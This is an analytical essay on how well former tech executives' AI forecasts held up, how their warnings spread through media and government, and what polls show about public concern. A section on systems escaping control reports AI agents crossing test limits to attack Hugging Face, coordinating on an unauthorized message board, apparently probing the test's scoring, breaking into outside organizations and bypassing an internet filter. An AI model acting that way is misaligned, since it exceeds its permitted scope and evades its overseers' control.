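Gawdat later brought his date for AGI forward to 2027. Whether he is right will depend on how AGI is defined. According to the Greek site Techblog, he told a conference in Barcelona in September 2026 that most uses don't need a machine better than everyone at everything, only one better than the average colleague, and that such machines already exist. He called waiting for AGI the biggest mistake people could make, and suggested that companies talk about it so much because they need to raise money. This is sensible advice for a business, but it also makes it matter less if his own forecast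 is wrong.

Gawdat's forecast of a dystopia is even harder to score. Gizmodo reports that he expected it to begin in 2027, but also that he had seen signs of it in 2024 and expected more in 2026. He said it would disrupt freedom, human connection, accountability, reality and power. Deepfakes, fraud and surveillance already affect all of these, so at the start of 2027 a supporter could call the forecast correct while a critic could say that nothing new had begun. Gawdat could have made the forecast easier to test by naming a figure, such as unemployment above 15 per cent in most rich countries by 2030. His claim in Barcelona that the world will be unrecognizable by the end of 2027 has the same problem.

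### Jobs

Speaking in Barcelona, Gawdat was more cautious about job losses than the headlines about him suggest. He said jobs were not disappearing the way the news claimed. AI had so far replaced mainly call-centre workers, he said, and several companies that had tried this lost money and customers and rehired people.

American data broadly support him. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Gawdat's account misses this kind of damage, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Other causes, such as excessive hiring during the pandemic, may explain part of the gap.

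He also used his own start-up, Emma.love, as evidence. In Barcelona he said that building it would once have taken about 400 engineers four years. His earlier figure was 350 developers. Nobody built the company that way, so neither number can be checked.

In a talk in April 2025, Schmidt said the industry believed AI would replace most programmers within a year. That forecast was clearly wrong. Programmers have since handed much of their coding to AI, but most still have jobs because someone has to decide what to build and check that it works. Lee avoided this mistake in *AI Superpowers* by predicting what AI would be technically able to do, without predicting how fast employers would use it. His forecast is safer but harder to judge, since people can disagree about whether AI could do a job that no employer has given it.

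### Systems that escape their makers' control

The most important warning in these books has no date. Gawdat argued that a machine smarter than its makers would get through their defences, and Suleyman argued that inventors soon lose control of what they make. Without a deadline, the warning can't be proven wrong, but events can make it more or less believable.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a test of hacking skills in AI agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized, though only some of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

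Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI said that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India.

These incidents confirm that AI agents can cross limits their makers set, work together to do so, and go unnoticed for days. Before 2026, sceptics could say this happened only in thought experiments and staged demonstrations. The incidents also support Gawdat's doubts about sealed environments.

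These incidents don't confirm that the machines had turned against people. The agents' developers had asked them to break into something as part of a hacking test, and in Anthropic's case human error had left real targets within reach. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. That resembles Bostrom's machine, which does harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, more than Gawdat's, which has instincts and feelings. The companies also stopped the agents once they knew what was happening. By Suleyman's definition, which includes the ability to shut a technology down, the companies lost control for a time and then regained it, whereas the books warn of a loss that nobody can reverse.

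The public knows about these cases largely because the companies and their victims reported them. Outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended without trouble or how many breaches went undetected.

In a smaller episode, one of the Fortune journalists asked Petersson's agent to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal was reasonable, because the journalist was a customer with no authority over the agent, and the agent had just rejected a forged letter from another customer.

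Suleyman estimated that AI with its own aims would not become a real concern for eight to twelve years. That may have been too long, since the attack on Hugging Face came after three years and could count as an example. But if the agents were only pursuing a high score on OpenAI's test, it is too early to judge his forecast.

### How expert panels did over the same years

Panels of experts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests of mathematics,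 general knowledge and reading.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Suleyman gave no probability for the first part of his test. If "I think it will be done" meant 80 per cent, he scored 0.64, which is bad but better than either panel's score on the Olympiad question.

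Long-range estimates have moved towards Gawdat's forecast. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results still expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which is 21 years after the date in *Scary Smart*. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

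The panels were most wrong about what AI could do in an examination, while Suleyman and Schmidt were wrong about what it would do in a business, where it has to deal with suppliers, customers and its own earlier mistakes for months. A panel that underestimated how soon AI would do well at the Olympiad might still have been right about how it would do on Amazon. If the institute had asked its experts in 2023 to forecast when AI would pass Suleyman's test, their forecasts and his could now be scored on the same question.

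## How the warnings spread beyond the books

Many of the disputed forecasts come from interviews, and most people probably see them in headlines. Usually, an author's book leads podcast hosts and conference organizers to invite him. They ask how bad things will get and when, and he answers more bluntly than he did in the book. Reporters write short news stories from the recording, and other reporters write stories based on those. Each step can reach more people but leaves less room for the argument.

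### What the books sold

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so most of the evidence comes from bestseller lists. The success of *The Coming Wave* is the best documented. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2023) shows it entering the list at number five, on sales for the week ending 9 September 2023. It was eleventh on a later LibraryAware list, and The Bestseller Observatory, an online archive, records three weeks on the New York Times list in all. Penguin also calls it a Sunday Times bestseller. It made the shortlist for the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, which Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong* won.

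None of this shows how many copies Suleyman sold, but Publishers Weekly (2024) counted 6,202 sales of *Genesis* in its first week, or about one for every 40,000 American adults. That put the book 21st on the magazine's list, two places below Malcolm Gladwell's latest book, which sold 7,329 copies in its eighth week. This is a small audience for a book by a former Secretary of State and a former head of Google, though the figure covers only the hardcover, and *Genesis* went on selling afterwards.

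*Superagency* was an "instant" New York Times and USA Today bestseller, according to the publisher's description on the website of the Denver bookshop Tattered Cover. It also came first in Porchlight's *January 2025 Business Bestellers* (2025), although it was published only on 28 January. Porchlight sells business books in bulk to companies, so the ranking may reflect employers' advance orders more than individual readers' choices.

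The popularity of Gawdat's *Scary Smart* is the hardest to judge. Pan Macmillan advertises that the Sunday Times selected the book, but gives neither sales figures nor a place on a bestseller list. The publisher dates a new edition to 8 December 2022, eight days after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people were trying a capable chatbot for the first time.

Judging by bestseller lists, Suleyman's and Hoffman's books sold well for serious nonfiction. But the lists are a poor measure of how many people took in the warnings, because they rank books against others selling that week, and people don't finish every book they buy.

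### From the book to the podcast

Gawdat owes much of his fame as a critic of AI to The Diary of a CEO, a popular British podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Its *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023) came out on 1 June and lasts almost two hours. Bartlett's title for it includes the phrase "Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out". "Finally" was misleading, because Gawdat had left Google in 2018 and had published a book on the dangers of AI twenty months before the episode.

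But the timing was better than in 2021. ChatGPT was six months old, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google a month earlier to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two days before the episode, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war.

Gawdat's book and its remedy both carried over to the podcast. The Diary Of A CEO's episode notes list his solutions for gaining control of AI among the topics and link to a shop that sells *Scary Smart*. They also list how AI will have radically changed the world by 2025, a prediction as hard to check as his later forecast for 2027.

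The podcast's audience is hard to compare with the book's because podcast apps and video sites count plays by different rules, and someone who leaves after a minute or two can count as much as someone who hears everything. But a podcast can reach more people than a book even if few listeners finish the episode. If a million people play an episode and only one in fifty stays to the end, 20,000 people will have heard the whole conversation, more than three times the number who bought *Genesis* in its first week. The other 980,000 may have heard about the danger but not the solutions, particularly if the host opened with the most alarming remarks, as many do.

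A long interview can explain an argument well. Reporters can also easily turn one into a news story by quoting a few striking sentences from two hours of talk, without having read the book.

### One interview, four stories

In August 2025 Gawdat appeared on Bartlett's podcast again, and at least four very different publications covered the interview. The business magazine Fortune published Burleigh (2025), *AI is gutting workforces*, on 6 August. About three and a half hours later, the entertainment site LADbible published Nair (2025), *Former Google executive issues bleak warning for next ’15 years of dystopia’*. The technology site Gizmodo covered the interview in the same period, as did the computer-game magazine PC Gamer, in *Former Google exec says AI's going to lead to a 'short-term dystopia'*. PC Gamer's reporter had watched the video but credited another site, Windows Central, for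 one of the quotations, so the stories were already spreading from one outlet to another.

All four headlines call Gawdat a former Google executive without naming him. Nair explicitly presents his old job as the reason to pay attention, telling readers that after years at Google he "might know a thing or two about tech and AI". A caption in Burleigh's article overstates the job, describing him as Google's former chief business officer, although he held that post only at Google X. PC Gamer reports that he left Google to form his AI start-up, Emma.love, but the podcast's own notes say he left to work on his happiness campaign.

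The stories differ much more in what they took from the interview.

| Outlet | Main point of the headline | When | What Gawdat wants people to do | What he expects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Chief executives don't see that AI will replace them too | Widespread job losses within 5 to 15 years | Replace "evil" leaders with AI | More moral leadership |
| Gizmodo | A 15-year dystopia | From 2027 | Press governments to regulate how people use AI | A possible utopia |
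| LADbible | "15 years of dystopia" | From 2027 | Nothing specific | A utopia, mentioned once |
| PC Gamer | A "short-term dystopia" without new jobs | No date | Stop treating work as life's purpose; spend less on weapons | Health care for all and an end to war, which the reporter doubts |

Gawdat predicted "12 to 15 years" of dystopia, but two of the headlines give only the higher number. LADbible's headline puts "15 years of dystopia" in quotation marks, although the article contains no such quotation. Only PC Gamer's headline includes the word "short-term", which indicates that he expects the bad period to end.

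The reporters also quoted different statements from him. Nair quotes him as saying there is "no escaping" the dystopia. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that changing it is "completely within our hands", though he doubted that humanity was aware enough to do so. The statements are compatible if he meant that people could prevent the dystopia but won't. Someone who read only LADbible would think he believed it would happen whatever people did.

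None of the four stories names *Scary Smart*, and Burleigh mentions only that Gawdat writes books on AI. The stories also leave out the book's remedy, which is better human behaviour. In the publisher's description, Gawdat tells the reader "you are the only one that can fix it". The news stories give an ordinary reader much less to do. Gizmodo comes closest by reporting his call to put pressure on governments, but only at the end.

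Journalists were only partly responsible for this loss. Gawdat himself had turned from upbringing to regulation by 2025, and he offered so many ideas in one conversation that each reporter could choose a different one. As a result, readers of all four publications got a similar forecast of trouble but four different impressions of what he wanted done about it.

The communication researcher Kim Witte argued in 1992 that people who feel threatened act to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject. Suleyman calls much the same reaction "pessimism aversion". If Witte is right, a bleak headline without a remedy could discourage some of the people Gawdat hoped to rouse.

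The stories did include criticism, though. PC Gamer's reporter found Gawdat more persuasive than most on job losses, but thought his hopes depended on AI taking over the planet, which might never happen. Until then, the reporter wrote, people would still be "pulling all the levers". His view was closer to Rifkind's 2021 objection than the views of some of the book's admirers were, and it reached people who might never read a book review.

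### A job title that doesn't expire

Similar headlines appeared in 2026. In January, Gawdat spoke to the interview channel London Real, and the Korean technology site ZDNet Korea covered the conversation in *전 구글 X 임원, 충격 경고…"AI, 도구 아니라 인간의 주인 될 것"* (2026), roughly "Former Google X executive's shocking warning: AI will be humanity's master, not a tool". Further in the article, Gawdat says that the real problem is human stupidity and that he wants to wake people up, not frighten them.

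He also claims that AI's abilities double every 5.7 months, while the computing power of chips doubles every 24. At that rate, AI's abilities would grow more than eighteenfold in the time chips took to double, but the article doesn't explain what the 5.7-month figure measures. The article ends with a notice that Claude and ChatGPT helped to write it, so AI systems are now helping to spread warnings about AI, and may be spreading mistakes too. It refers to a Chinese model called DeepSeek R3, but the model that had startled the industry a year earlier was R1. Either Gawdat or the people and programs that wrote up the interview could have made the error.

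In September 2026, the headline on Techblog's report from Barcelona again began with "Former Google executive", followed by his prediction that the world would be unrecognizable by the end of 2027. He based this on an "agentic explosion" he expected within a year, led by AI agents able to work on long tasks. The headline left out his more cautious remarks about jobs in the same talk.

By then Gawdat had been away from Google for eight years, which a headline has no room to explain. "Former Google executive" suggests someone who left recently, and the label would apply equally to a manager who left last week.

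### How Schmidt and Suleyman reached governments

Schmidt and Suleyman reached people in power more directly, and their books played a smaller part. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The other members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Jason Matheny, who later led RAND. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, eight months before *The Age of AI* came out.

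The commission wanted the government to increase spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden and Xi agreed on a similar principle in November 2024. Many officials and arms-control experts supported the idea, so Schmidt can't claim the agreement as his own, but he had recommended it to the government in an official report more than three years before *Genesis* was published.

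Suleyman gained access to the White House as the head of an AI company. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Suleyman's sixteen-month-old company, Inflection. The companies promised to let outsiders test their systems before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. The testing resembles the audits in Suleyman's ten steps. But *The Coming Wave* was not published until September, so its success with readers can't explain why the White House included his company.

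On 19 October 2023, two weeks before Britain held an international summit on AI safety, the Financial Times published an article by Schmidt and Suleyman, which also appears on Suleyman's website as *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wanted an International Panel on AI Safety similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

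Computer scientists, rather than diplomats or political appointees, would run the panel. It would regularly report which AI models existed, what they could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, it would neither conduct its own basic research nor propose policies. Companies would report to it voluntarily, and if they withheld information, the panel would rely on public sources.

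Eight days later, the Carnegie Endowment published a summary of the plan by seven authors, including Matheny, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a panel that deals only with safety and security, develops internationally recognized tests, has stable funding and acquires no power to regulate. Carnegie's note on Schmidt still describes him as chairman of the national security commission, which had closed two years earlier.

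The plan is much more modest than the proposals in Suleyman's book. *The Coming Wave* calls for states to license the most powerful systems, whereas the article, published six weeks later, warns them against rushing into "over-regulating" before they understand the technology. A fact-finding panel could be a sensible start, and the article stresses that it is achievable, but it would leave companies as free as before to build whatever they liked.

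Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) agrees that politicians need to understand AI but objects to relying on experts, who it says make some of the most misleading claims about the technology. The article predicts that the panel would be neither objective nor impartial. This criticism is too sweeping, because experts also correct each other's exaggerations, as the researchers behind Facebook's bargaining chatbots did. The authors' interests are a better reason for suspicion, since Suleyman and Amodei ran AI companies and Schmidt had invested in one.

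Another weakness in the comparison with climate science is that climate researchers publish most of their measurements for others to check, whereas much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that make it. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to protect the companies' intellectual property. Companies might then tell the panel more, but outsiders would have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

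News coverage shortened this proposal too. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* puts Schmidt's old job first and reports that he and Suleyman wanted a panel to "oversee" AI, although the plan gave the panel no power over anybody. Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind, soon supported a similar body and publicly asked for more than Schmidt and Suleyman had in their article. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that he also wanted more regulation and an international research centre like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory.

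### The book or the address book

Schmidt and Suleyman did not mention either man's book in the article and had little need to. Schmidt had advised the government before he published on AI, and Suleyman had taken part in White House discussions before his book came out. They also knew their co-authors from elsewhere. Matheny had served on Schmidt's commission and had praised *The Coming Wave*. By comparison, Gawdat had the same former employer and a popular podcast interview that summer, but he was not among the seven authors.

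*The Coming Wave* may still have helped. Gates has recommended it to heads of state, and a leader who had read it would have known what Suleyman meant by containment before meeting him. A book can also give an executive a reason to talk to officials about society instead of his products. Such influence would leave few public traces. But the order of events suggests that the authors' positions gave them access to officials, and that the books at most made people more willing to listen.

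### What became of the panel

France and Canada had announced plans for an IPCC for AI in December 2018, before Schmidt and Suleyman took up the idea, but by the time the body started work in 2020 it had become a looser partnership of governments. The British government was also interested by October 2023. *The AI IPCC*, a newsletter from that month, mentions reports that Britain would announce an advisory group on this model, and presents Schmidt and Suleyman as supporters of the move. It also notes opposition from LeCun, who called the regulation of AI research "incredibly counterproductive".

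On 26 October, a week after the Financial Times article, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC. The earlier reports suggest that his officials were working on the plan before the article appeared. Schmidt and Suleyman may have strengthened his case, or they may simply have known what governments were about to do and backed it publicly.

The countries at the summit agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About thirty countries nominated advisers. As the two executives had wanted, the reports summarize research without recommending particular policies. But they draw mainly on published evidence, so there has been less progress toward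 having companies routinely share confidential information with the panel.

The United Nations created a second body, a 40-member international scientific panel on AI. The UN's advisory group on AI, which included Bremmer, recommended such a panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly established it in August 2025. It has a broader scope than Suleyman and colleagues had proposed, covering the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as safety, but it excludes military uses. Member states also approve the appointments, which brings in some of the politics that the seven authors had hoped to avoid.

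The panel was therefore the former executives' most successful proposal, but also one of their least demanding, because governments could accept it without restraining any company or giving up any advantage over a rival.

### Who gives the warning in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people who worked at AI companies, or had just left, were giving warnings that had once been unusual coming from a former executive. Amodei, who had earlier co-written the panel proposal, was now asking for a slower race. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

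Alexandr Wang, Schmidt's co-author on deterrence, went further in describing the danger. In a post reported by Common Dreams, he warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are. He said society should not accept a "handover" to AI and wanted the industry to leave its "default path". He wrote the post after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which nobody had yet verified. His warning is close to what Gawdat wrote in 2021, but Wang runs the laboratory at Meta that is trying to build superintelligence.

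Some employees resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. The following week, Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, said that AI could become uncontrollable and had "the potential to kill us all". AFP's report on him ran in the Jamaica Observer as *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026).

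Headlines introduce both Chughtai and Gawdat as "Ex-Google", but the two men had very different jobs. Chughtai worked as an engineer at an AI laboratory until two months before he spoke. Gawdat managed business operations at Google X and left before the first GPT model was a few months old. Readers who skim the headlines could easily assume that both men speak from the same kind of experience.

Suleyman, now a serving executive, is still promoting containment, the remedy his book proposed. His website advertises a newer article, *AI Containment: 10 practical steps*, with the remark that this was the year AI agents "started testing the walls". The title recalls the ten steps in *The Coming Wave*, but the article focuses more on engineering and presents provable verification as the way to make containment more than rhetoric.

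American legislators who want to restrict AI cite people inside the industry. After Wang's post, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked how many more "engineers and scientists" at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated those companies. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent and has said Congress has perhaps a year left to act. Hinton is a former Google vice president, but politicians quote him as a Nobel Prize-winning scientist.

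Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new agency with a seat in the Cabinet. The legislators accept the insiders' description of the danger but not their view of what to do about it. In his book, Suleyman rejected a general halt, and Wang's post included no request for government intervention.

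Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this still gives the industry too much influence. He agreed with most of Wang's post but noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China. He also wanted public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry" and elected governments to set the agenda instead.

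## Whether the books changed public concern

Americans are more worried about AI than they were shortly after *Scary Smart* came out in 2021. But nearly all the rise in the longest-running poll came before *The Coming Wave* was published, so Suleyman's book can't explain it. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether reading any of the former executives' books makes people more concerned.

### The rise of 2023

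The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly asks adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six surveys.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | What had happened since the survey before |
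|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | First survey; *Scary Smart* and *AI 2041* were already out |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Release of ChatGPT, twelve days earlier |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google, the statement on extinction risk |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | *The Coming Wave* |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | *Genesis* and *Superagency* |
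| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

Concern rose by 15 points in all, 14 of them between December 2022 and the first week of August 2023. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) is based on a survey of 11,201 adults that ended about a month before *The Coming Wave* went on sale. The press had reported Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" by then, but a few articles about it could hardly have made 36 million more adults concerned.

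Concern has stayed level since. Pew put the margin of error for its 2026 survey at 1.8 points, or about 4.7 million adults. *The Coming Wave* and *Genesis* could therefore have persuaded a few million people without the survey detecting it. They could also have kept concern from falling, if people were otherwise getting used to AI. The figures do make it unlikely that either book caused a large and lasting rise in concern.

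The effect of *Scary Smart* is less clear, because Pew has no survey from before it appeared. Concern was 37 per cent a few weeks after publication and 38 per cent about a year later, so the book had no visible effect in its first fourteen months. But Pew changed its wording between those two surveys, which could have hidden a small change. Gawdat's "emergency" podcast of 1 June 2023 came during the period when concern jumped, but so did several better-known events, and their effects can't be separated using Pew's figures. Pew also polls only Americans, while Gawdat's publisher and podcast host are both British.

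ChatGPT is the most likely main cause of the rise in concern, although a Pew survey that began twelve days after its release, in December 2022, found almost no change. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried a chatbot, and warnings about AI became front-page news, partly because readers now knew what the warnings were about. ChatGPT may have raised concern both through what it could do and by giving existing critics an audience.

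More Americans had also heard of AI by August 2023, but this doesn't fully explain the rise. The previous December, 31 per cent of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, against about 39 per cent of those who had heard a little. If the only change had been that people moved from hearing a little to hearing a lot, overall concern should have fallen slightly. Instead, the share who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 among those who had heard a little. Either people were hearing different things about AI, or they had begun to take the same things more seriously. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that it was a "notable shift in public opinion".

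Wider use of AI has not raised average concern any further. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently, while concern barely changed. But Pew also reports that concern kept rising among young adults, and that the share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Lee had put jobs first in 2018, but young people looking for work can tell without reading a book that employers are hiring fewer beginners.

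### Polls on extinction and control

Pew's question is about daily life, so it could miss a growing fear of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so people who list it do so unprompted. The share who listed AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest survey, from 2026.

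The Observatory used about 300 people from a paid online panel, so a difference of less than about five points between two of its surveys could easily be chance. The three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024, the year in which *The Coming Wave* was a bestseller, is within that range. The nine- and ten-point rises that followed are too large to dismiss as chance. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 caused the latest one. None of the books by Gawdat, Suleyman or Schmidt discussed here came out during that period. The Observatory warns that some participants did not take the questions seriously and that the 34 per cent means little by itself.

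Other evidence on the trend is contradictory. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. It credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public interest in AI risk. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include two Seismic staff members, says that such concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. The polls may have worded their questions differently, which could explain the apparent fall.

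Question wording matters in polls about human extinction from AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll on whether extinction is likely, The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll on how large the risk is, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured whether people are concerned about it.

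| Source | Sample and dates | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain to, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans, released 30 September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

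These answers are compatible, because someone can be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely. Part of the difference may also reflect a real change in opinion, since several AI researchers gave dire warnings in September. An author could cite the 73 per cent figure as evidence that the public shared his fears, while a sceptic could cite the 27 per cent figure as evidence against this.

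Few people act as though they expect extinction. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, and only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and named AI. If the books were meant to make AI a political priority, they had not done so by June 2026.

Polls also find wide support for caution. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a measure Suleyman calls for in his first step. The institute campaigns for regulation, but it also shows how much such results depend on the question. Support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the institute described it, a gap larger than the total rise in Pew's series.

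People are more willing to slow AI down than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to end AI development, because most thought the United States had to compete with China. More of them worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing harm on its own. Suleyman and Schmidt make both points, but respondents could have reached them from news about fraud and Chinese models.

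In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. To cause this change, the books would have had to persuade liberals but hardly any conservatives. Party politics is a simpler explanation, since Donald Trump has rejected limits on AI and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

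The other clue is how many people follow AI news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which would be almost 180 million adults nationwide. A slowdown would be good according to 55 per cent and bad according to 13 per cent. The share who said AI was harming society had risen from 36 to 39 per cent in a month, which may be chance in a sample of that size.

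### How many people the books would have to persuade

A rough calculation shows how little of the rise the books could have caused directly. It depends on four assumptions:

- The United States has about 260 million adults.
- The 15-point rise in Pew's series represents 39 million more people who are mainly concerned.
- A million American adults have read one of the alarming books. This is generous, given that *Genesis* sold 6,202 hardcovers in its first week.
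- Reading the book changed the minds of 2 per cent of them. Peter McCluskey suggested this figure for *The Coming Wave*, but it was only a guess.

On these assumptions, the books persuaded 20,000 people, or about one in 1,950 of the 39 million. That would raise Pew's figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. The next table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| People reached | Share who become concerned | Number persuaded | Share of the 39 million |
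|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million readers | 2% | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 million readers | 20% | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 million readers | 100% | 1 million | 2.6% |
| 50 million people through other media | 2% | 1 million | 2.6% |
| 200 million people through other media | 2% | 4 million | 10% |
| 200 million people through other media | 20% | 40 million | 103% |

Even if every reader had changed their mind, the books would account for less than 3 per cent of the rise. Any large effect must have come through podcasts, interviews, headlines and conversation. For the books to explain a tenth of the rise, those other channels would have had to persuade about 194 people for every reader persuaded by a book. If those channels, like the books, changed one mind in fifty, they would have had to reach 194 million adults, or three-quarters of the country's adult population.

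Reaching 194 million people is a lot, but headlines can do it over several years. McCluskey suspected that a book might have more influence through the podcasts and reviews it leads to than through people reading it. The persuasion rate would be harder to achieve. A headline contains much less argument than a book, and many people who click on a warning about AI are already worried. The authors also had to compete with Hinton, Altman and others in the news, so most of the 194 million would have heard similar warnings elsewhere.

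The calculation has two weaknesses. Pew's figures show only the net change, so more than 39 million people may have become concerned while others stopped. The calculation also treats all readers equally, although one senator who finishes *The Coming Wave* may matter more than a thousand other readers.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds. In an early example, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50, gave each group a news article or video about extinction from AI, and asked participants the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 per cent of a group either added AI to their list of likely causes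 of extinction or moved it higher.

This study had no control group, and participants who saw the same question twice, with a warning in between, could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The Observatory also did not check whether the effect lasted, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If half of this one lasted, the average estimate would settle at about 17 per cent. A follow-up study added more articles and videos and asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

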